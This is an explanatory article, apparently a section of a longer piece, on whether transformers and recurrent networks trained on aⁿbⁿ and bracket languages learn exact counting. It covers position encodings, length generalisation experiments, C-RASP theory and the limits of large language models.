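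A transformer with fixed weights and only continuous operations of bounded steepness cannot be an exact solution of this kind. As n grows, the two averages approach each other and so do the outputs, but one output should predict a b and the other the end, each with near-certainty. Step 1 of Lan and colleagues' argument is that the architecture can express the exact solution, and for transformers this depends on the details. A step function that jumps at 0 would make the exact solution expressible. Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers at each position to a common spread, could do the same by enlarging a small difference, within the limits of rounding. Recurrent cells are also limited by rounding, although Bhattamishra and colleagues calculate that with r bits their construction works up to lengths exponential in r.

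The training strings also don't determine a single threshold. If the longest training string has n = 21, the smallest average that must count as "one b to go" is 1/42, so any threshold between 0 and 1/42 gets every training string right. A threshold halfway along that range, at 1/84, fails just past n = 42. Doubling the largest n the transformer can handle requires a threshold half as far from 0, whereas a leaking recurrent counter needs a weight four times as precise. The transformer's error does not build up from step to step, but plain cross-entropy still does little to favour the exact threshold over nearby ones.

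### What trained transformers do

Bhattamishra and colleagues examined the internals of a small transformer they had trained on two interleaved kinds of bracket, each of which must balance separately. Its attention weights were nearly uniform. Opening and closing brackets had values of similar size and opposite sign, and the attention layer's output had a correlation of about 0.99 with the ratio of depth to length.

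A quantity can correlate with a network's activity without the network using it, so Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, changed the internal activity of trained networks and observed the effect on their output. Their task is close to aⁿbⁿ: the network reads between 1 and 20 symbols and a trigger, then must produce the same number of response symbols and stop. The LSTMs and GRUs kept one count that rose before the trigger and fell after it. The two-layer transformers without position encodings recomputed the difference between the number of symbols before and after the trigger from the whole string at each step. Both kinds of network solved the task, but the held-out values of n (4, 9, 14 and 17) all lie within the training range, so the results do not show how far either method extends beyond it.

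### What position encodings add and spoil

An average ignores order, so most transformers include position encodings, numbers that indicate where each symbol is in the string. Next-symbol prediction on aⁿbⁿ doesn't require them, because the correct probabilities depend only on the current symbol and the difference between the counts. A causal mask, which hides later symbols, already limits the average at each symbol to that symbol and the ones before it.

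Some related languages require a start marker or position encodings. Without either, attention produces the same average after every a in a run of a's, so the network cannot distinguish the third a from the thirtieth. It can still predict aⁿbⁿ, because the chance of another a stays at 0.7 throughout the run. But it fails on brackets with a maximum depth of 2 or more, where it must detect when the limit rules out another opening bracket. A start marker removes this obstacle because its share of the average falls as the string grows.

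Encodings can also do harm on longer strings, where the network meets positions on which it never trained. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. All the networks below scored 100% at those lengths, and the table shows how many longer strings they got entirely right:

| Network | aⁿbⁿcⁿ, 51–100 | aⁿbⁿcⁿ, 101–150 | Two brackets, 51–100 | Two brackets, 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
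| Transformer, causal mask only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 62.1% | 5.3% | 85.2% | 63.3% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 31.3% | 22.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% |
| LSTM | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

The masked transformer scored perfectly on aⁿbⁿcⁿ up to three times the training length, about as far as many LSTMs in earlier studies got before they failed. It was trained with squared error to predict the set of permitted next symbols, so its scores do not show whether a transformer would learn the true probabilities.

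Later experimenters reduced the problem of unseen positions by starting the numbering at a random point, so that every position number appears in training. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, did this and still found large differences between position encodings. Rotary encodings, which adjust attention scores by the distance between positions, favour recent symbols. Chang and Bisk suspect that this makes it hard for a network to attend by symbol alone, which it must do to compute a plain average.

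### Counting beyond the training range

Chang and Bisk required their networks to name the count after every symbol, which is harder than comparing two counts. In one version, the string began with a number, such as 45, and the network had to continue from there, giving 46 after the first a and 47 after the second. The network therefore learned the order of the number words up to 100 while training on strings of at most 50 a's, and it was then tested on strings of 51 to 100.

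The best of five runs of a four-layer transformer with rotary encodings got 98.9% of the new counts right. Accuracy was 83.8% with an encoding that stores the position in a single number, and between 46% and 52% for the other three variants, including the one without encodings. The rotary network failed when the test strings were four times as long as the training strings. Single-layer Elman networks and LSTMs solved this version perfectly, but three newer recurrent designs (S4, Mamba and RWKV) did much worse.

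These failures do not show that a transformer must fail on aⁿbⁿ, where a network only has to distinguish a count of 0 from any count above 0. A network that outputs the count itself needs a different output for 73 than for 74. The LSTMs' perfect score at twice the training length does not establish that they count exactly, either.

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) came closer with Dyck-1. They trained transformers on 8,192 strings of 8 to 32 bracket pairs and tested them on up to 256 pairs, eight times the longest training string. They combined three network sizes with nine ways of encoding position and ran each combination with five random seeds. One of the 135 runs succeeded at every tested length. It used a four-layer network with a start marker and no position encodings. The other four runs with the same settings did not.

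Success required getting 90% of strings entirely right at each length, so even this network may miscount. The test also increased the count less than the length, because Altabaa and colleagues drew uniformly from all balanced strings. The typical maximum depth of such strings grows only with the square root of their length, from about 9 at 32 pairs to about 27 at 256. For a counter that averages, though, greater length is harder to handle than a higher count.

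The training set-up makes these runs informative about the objective. There was no weight penalty to pull the networks away from exact weights. The targets were again the sets of permitted next symbols, so there were no accidental frequencies to fit, and very short strings did not dominate the sample. The remaining possible causes of failure are the architecture, the limited range of training lengths and the search, which may not have fitted even the training strings in every run. The architecture was evidently adequate in the one successful configuration. There, the difference between the successful run and the other four came from the random seed, as one would expect if several solutions fit the training strings and the search determines which one is found.

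### The C-RASP theory

One line of theory leads to a more hopeful conclusion than Lan and colleagues reach. It holds that, for certain tasks, a learner that prefers simple transformers must eventually find one that works on inputs longer than those in training. The theory describes those tasks with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs translate into transformers. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not".

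Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that Dyck-1, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Majority (more 1s than 0s) all have C-RASP programs that use no position information. They do not list aⁿbⁿ, but it is simpler than aⁿbⁿcⁿ and a program for it is short:

- A = the number of a's so far
- B = the number of b's so far
- V = the number of a's so far that came after some b
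- accept if A = B and V = 0

On aabb, the program ends with A = B = 2 and V = 0, so it accepts. On abab, the second a comes after a b, so V is 1 and the program rejects. The theory therefore covers aⁿbⁿ as a recognition task. It should also cover next-symbol prediction, because the same counts determine which of the four rows of true probabilities applies. The predictions would have a tiny error because a softmax cannot output 0.

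The learner in the theory is an idealisation. At stage n it receives the target's correct outputs on every string of up to n/2 symbols. Among all transformers that can read n symbols and reproduce those outputs exactly, it chooses one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. Complexity here is a sum of several quantities:

- the number of layers and attention heads,
- the bits of precision in the weights and attention scores,
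- the largest rank of the matrices that carry values through attention (the number of independent directions they use),
- the largest norms of the weight matrices and vectors, and
- a term that grows with attention based on position alone, to discourage accidental links between distant positions.

Huang and colleagues proved a guarantee for tasks that one fixed set of operations can solve at all lengths, using positions only locally or periodically. For every n above some N₀, the transformer the learner chooses is correct up to length n, although it has been fitted only up to n/2. The proof relies on the limit on complexity, which leaves the learner only finitely many different algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm fails at some finite length, and is ruled out once the training strings are that long.

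For example, suppose the averaging counter stores its threshold with p bits after the point, so that the smallest value above 0 is 2⁻ᵖ. With 8 bits this is 1/256. If the training strings include one with n above 128, its average with one b to come is below 1/256, so every positive threshold gives a wrong answer and only 0 remains. Each extra bit here doubles the length of training string needed to rule out the positive thresholds.

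The theorem does not give a value for N₀. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), later work showed that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP in general, and that the bounds are exponential for a finite-precision fragment. That paper obtains polynomial bounds by measuring strings after compression, with repeated blocks written as powers. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension called C\*-RASP, whose guarantee also assumes an idealised learner.

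C-RASP predicts fairly well which tasks trained transformers can generalise to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. Across 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages (those a finite automaton can recognise), success tracked whether a C-RASP program exists for the task. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for regular languages, with training up to length 200 and testing up to 500. These experiments did not include aⁿbⁿ or Dyck-1.

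Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do. C-RASP's predictions matched 13 of their 16 results on longer inputs, more than any other theory's. One of those matches, unbounded Dyck-1, counted as a success because one run in 135 succeeded. C-RASP was wrong about brackets with a limited depth, for which a program exists but no configuration succeeded at all lengths. Evidently, ordinary training can fail to find a short program even when one exists.

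### Whether the theory contradicts the case against weight penalties

Huang and colleagues prove that a learner with a norm-like preference finds the rule, whereas Lan and colleagues found that L1 and L2 penalties favour a network that miscounts. The two results rest on different assumptions:

| | C-RASP theory | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer, step functions allowed | LSTM with sigmoid gates |
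| Data | All strings up to a length that keeps growing | One random sample, mostly short strings |
| Fit to the data | Must be exact | May get worse if the penalty falls by more |
| Penalty | Layers, heads, rank, bits and largest norms | Sum of all weights' absolute values or squares |

The third row matters most. The idealised learner uses complexity only to choose among transformers that already reproduce every training output. It can never accept a worse fit in return for smaller weights, the trade-off that pulls an LSTM's forget gate out of saturation. An objective with the large coefficients that Lan and colleagues tried is about as far from this rule as possible.

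The measure of complexity also differs from an ordinary weight penalty. It counts bits of precision, somewhat as description length does, and it allows step functions, so a perfectly sharp threshold at 0 needs no large weight. In a transformer that has to produce the same sharpness with ordinary weights, an L1 or L2 penalty would discourage the large output weights in the table above, much as it discourages saturated gates. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that standard training does not include their measure, although they argue that ordinary starting weights tend to keep the position term small.

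Even under the theory, the simplest transformer that fits all strings up to n = 21 may be wrong at n = 50. The theory's guarantee concerns training lengths that grow without limit, while Lan and colleagues' result concerns one sample of fixed size, so they can both be true. But the theory weakens any general claim that a preference for small norms leads away from exact counting, because under its conditions that preference helps select the exact rule.

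Nobody has run the matching experiment on transformers, which would compare the values of penalised objectives for a transformer that counts aⁿbⁿ exactly and for a trained one. The closest test, in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, used parity, and the search failed long before the ranking of solutions could matter. Parity also has no C-RASP program, so results on it are a poor guide to counting.

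### What carries over to large language models

Most large language models are transformers, and their first stage of training minimises cross-entropy on text. Part of the diagnosis applies to that stage with little change. Cross-entropy weights each situation by how often it occurs, and few texts depend on whether a string has 500 or 501 matching symbols. A model that counts approximately therefore has almost the same cross-entropy as one that counts exactly.

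The numerical results do not transfer in the same way. The factor of 0.7ⁿ comes from one small grammar, and the penalty coefficients come from one set of experiments with an LSTM. Language models learn many tasks at once, from data that includes text explaining counting and code that performs it. Later stages of training may reward correct answers directly, which changes the objective. Models also read tokens that may contain several letters, so a row of a's may not reach the network as one symbol per letter. Comparisons of objectives on small networks do not show whether an exact counter would rank first under this mixture of tasks and objectives.

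Altabaa and colleagues tested five language models, including the August 2025 version of GPT-5, on the same tasks as their small transformers. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. None solved Dyck-1 at 128 bracket pairs. But they also failed on long inputs for Majority, which small transformers learned and extended to eight times the training length, so the failure on Majority cannot come from a general inability of transformers to count and compare. Altabaa and colleagues suggest the training data, tokenization and training recipe as possible causes.

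When GPT-5 could reason in writing before answering, it solved most of the tasks at all tested lengths. Dyck-1 remained an exception. Altabaa and colleagues think the answer format, which required listing the permitted next symbols after every bracket, probably caused those failures.

Writing out steps changes the problem because the model can keep a running tally in its text, and each step only has to add or subtract 1. Given enough steps, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation. The tally can still contain errors, however. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, only about 14% of tallies over 2,000 symbols would be error-free. A model with tools can avoid these errors by writing a short program that compares the two counts. The answer is then correct for any string that fits in memory, whether or not the network's weights could count past 72.
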